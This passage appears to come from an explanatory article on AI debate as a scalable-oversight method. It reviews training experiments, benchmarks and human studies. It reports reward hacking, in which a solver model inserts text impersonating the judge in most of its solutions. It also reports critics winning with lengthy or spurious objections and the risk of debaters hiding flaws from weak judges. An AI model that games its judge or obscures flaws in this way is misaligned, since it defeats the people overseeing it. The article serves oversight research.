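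The estimator should also state probabilities. Developers can ask a language model the same question many times and count the answers, or use the probability the model assigns to "true" as the next word. Brown-Cohen and co-authors suggest having both models read an argument step by step and comparing their probabilities for each claim. Repeated sampling could also make the joint distribution manageable. If a model judges all nine subclaims in each response, developers can use many responses to see which errors occur together, without writing out 512 probabilities.

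Experiments should also keep the consistency reward in each round and the judge's direct check at the end.

### An attempt with language models

Guan and Hou, both at Harvard, describe their 2026 experiment as the first complete test of the protocol with trained language models. They worked from the 2025 version of the theory and published in June, a month before the corrected version appeared.

The prover and the estimator started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about a billion parameters, and then trained separately. They debated multiple-choice reading questions from the QuALITY dataset. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct, which the prover then broke into subclaims. Two much more capable models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. They checked each final claim several times, and the majority verdict counted.

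Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three full debates for each question in a batch. The estimator updated in every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. Always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, and perfect forecasts give a score of 0.

Guan and Hou updated the prover every fifth iteration with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The prover's reward encouraged subclaims on which the estimator was wrong and decompositions that led to correct answers. A penalty discouraged the prover from drifting too far from the original model, as measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability.

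For comparison, debates were also run on 300 held-out questions without training either model. The estimator's Brier score varied widely. A few debates had a score of zero, which normally means a perfect prediction, but in these the estimator had failed to output a valid probability.

Training changed little. The estimator's score avoided some of the worst values early on, but it stayed noisy and did not improve steadily. The estimator's accuracy, averaged over five iterations at a time, hovered around 0.6. Guan and Hou don't report what share of the subclaims was true, so it is unclear whether this beats giving the same answer every time. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. Its KL divergence stayed almost flat, which means the prover behaved much as it had before training.

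Guan and Hou repeated the experiment with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, but these larger models did no better. The estimator's score still fluctuated heavily, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. Training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory.

A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model shows how poor the debates were. The prover's first subclaim did not properly represent the main claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator had access to the passage but gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level.

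Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. They attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what a model can learn through gradient-based training, which improves it by many small adjustments. They also report in the abstract that the models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the prover's behaviour barely changed and its reward stayed at or below zero.

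### What the experiment tested

The experiment differed from the theory in several ways that affect how to read the result.

| | In the theory | In Guan and Hou's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Answer under debate | The prover's own answer | An answer from a base model or from the list of options |
| Estimator's statement | A joint distribution over all the answers | One probability for each subclaim |
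| Estimator's aim | To reduce the prover's reward | To reduce his Brier score |
| Judge | Less capable than the debaters | Far more capable than the debaters |
| Protection against small errors | A stable argument | A majority vote over repeated checks |

When the prover was assigned a randomly chosen option, it usually had to defend a false claim. Under the soundness theorem, it should then receive almost no reward against a good estimator, so an average reward near zero does not by itself mean the protocol failed. A prover that defends assigned answers also gets no practice in choosing true ones.

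The Brier score also gives the estimator less reason than the protocol does to remove small errors. If one of his probabilities is 0.1 too high, his score worsens by only 0.1², or 0.01, on average. Under the protocol, a prover who can recognise the error gains the full 0.1 if she takes that claim to the last round. With ρ = 3 and three levels, this gain is about eight times an honest prover's guaranteed payoff. The Brier score also counts errors on all the labelled subclaims, while the prover needs only one error she can exploit.

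Guan and Hou also describe no reward for consistency between rounds, and separate probabilities wouldn't have been enough to calculate one.

Repeated checks by the judge can reduce random errors in the verdicts, but they don't make an argument stable, because the estimator can still lower its probabilities slightly across the subclaims.

The strength of the judge may matter most. Debate is supposed to help a weak judge supervise stronger models, but here models that struggled with the passage argued before a judge that could read it easily. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic gives a weaker judge a better signal about which answers are correct only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An estimator with an accuracy of 0.6 could hardly have met that condition.

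Guan and Hou argue that the failure was structural, not a result of model size or their implementation of the protocol. The runs with larger models support this only weakly, because 8 billion parameters is still small and those runs were short. The prover was updated once every five iterations, so it received only 20 updates in 100 iterations and 24 in 120. To show that the incentives were at fault, the experiment would need a prover that learned to earn more reward while its answers got worse. This prover hardly learned anything, so what it would have learned remains unknown.

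They list small models, shallow debates and the lack of direct training for good decompositions as limitations, which supports this more cautious reading. They suggest that larger experiments might test obfuscation better. They announce two trained comparisons, a model that answers directly and an ordinary recursive debate, but give no results for either. They also don't report accuracy on held-out questions after training.

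The experiment provides evidence that the protocol is hard to train in practice. The estimator received five updates for each prover update, in line with the designers' advice, but did not come close to a best response. Bad subclaims also made every other part of training harder, because a judge can't give a useful verdict on a claim that has little to do with the question.

Guan and Hou propose tackling these problems one at a time. Researchers would start with claims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in a passage, and measure how consistent the verdicts are. They would then collect coherent decompositions and train the estimator on those alone until it did well on new ones. Next, the prover would train against a fixed estimator, perhaps choosing from a short list of claim types. The two models would train together only after that, and tests with deep arguments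 and hidden flaws would come last.

### Training with simpler debates

Researchers have had more success with debates that don't break claims into subclaims. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The model played both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged whether the solver's final answer was correct, and its verdicts determined how the two roles split the reward.

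The comparison was ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the judge scores the solution without input from a critic. This can lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. The solver soon began inserting text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and it did so in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

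With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers against the correct ones. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines. More importantly, accuracy held steady after the peak. This matters because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when a model has peaked, so they can't stop training at that point.

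This success depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, which the judge tended to believe, and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver's accuracy improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

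An estimator who only states probabilities can't win in this way, which is a practical argument for his restricted role. Kenton and colleagues also found that a critic given the correct labels learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The estimator doesn't have to persuade anyone, because his probabilities enter the reward formula directly. The prover still writes the subclaims, however, and could learn to word them in ways that sway the judge.

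Kenton and colleagues trained both roles at the same time, giving each about half of every batch, so their method doesn't follow the leader-follower advice. Their experiment also provides little evidence about obfuscation, because the judge could read the whole solution and only had to decide whether its final answer was right.

Researchers can study such games with less compute by selecting among a model's outputs instead of training it. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions to a problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The group favoured the solutions that did best with the judge and the critiques that most weakened the solutions. This imitates the pressure of training, though it can't show what a model would learn across many problems.

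Arcadia Alignment's main tests covered 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Adding a critic generally improved the accuracy of the chosen solutions, but selecting the strongest critiques made no detectable difference compared with using ordinary ones. They suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or the pressure on the solver too weak, for a stronger critic to matter. The result may also not carry over to prover-estimator debate, where the soundness guarantee has to hold against a prover who searches for any error in the estimator's probabilities. If it did carry over, developers might not need an estimator close to the best response.

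The group next plans to look for protocols that reward splitting a problem into simpler subclaims. Their method becomes expensive as debates get longer because the number of outputs multiplies at each turn. One question with all three turns required 52,500 model calls and cost about $500.

### Testing for obfuscation with people

None of these training experiments measured how often a debater wins by hiding a flaw that nobody can find. The physics debates that Barnes and Christiano ran with people in 2020 address that question much more directly.

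More recent human studies have had other aims. In the main experiment of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate and chose again. About half of them started with a false general belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single AI made no significant difference. When groups took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

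These results show that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but they don't test obfuscation. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, which left no room for a large argument with a hidden flaw. Even after the debate, individual judges were wrong more than 40% of the time.

Barnes wants human studies to show very high accuracy, which also reduces the number of debates they need. Judges who were wrong 10% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of judging 29 debates without a mistake, so a perfect record over 29 debates is good evidence of a lower error rate. By comparison, detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 65% would take about 1,500 debates under each condition. The 29 debates would have to cover varied questions, though, because a dishonest debater needs only one kind of question where it can successfully hide a flaw.

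Accuracy alone can still be misleading. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge who believes whatever an AI system claims. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate while providing no oversight.

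Sudhir and colleagues therefore compare how well the same system does when it argues for the true answer and when it argues for the false one. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the system argues for it, and the false answer 0.6 when the system argues for that instead, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A score of zero means the system does no better by arguing for the truth.

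In prover-estimator debate, researchers can similarly compare the prover's average payoffs for true and false answers. The difference was only 0.00015 in the example of the number that really is prime, so this comparison would also reveal a failure to reward true claims.

To measure such differences, researchers have to make a debater argue for a false answer. Sudhir and colleagues do this by instructing a model to lie, and acknowledge that the result depends on how well current models can imitate a dishonest one. A model that lies only on request may not try to hide the flaws in its argument, so a study with untrained debaters could miss the obfuscation that training would reward.
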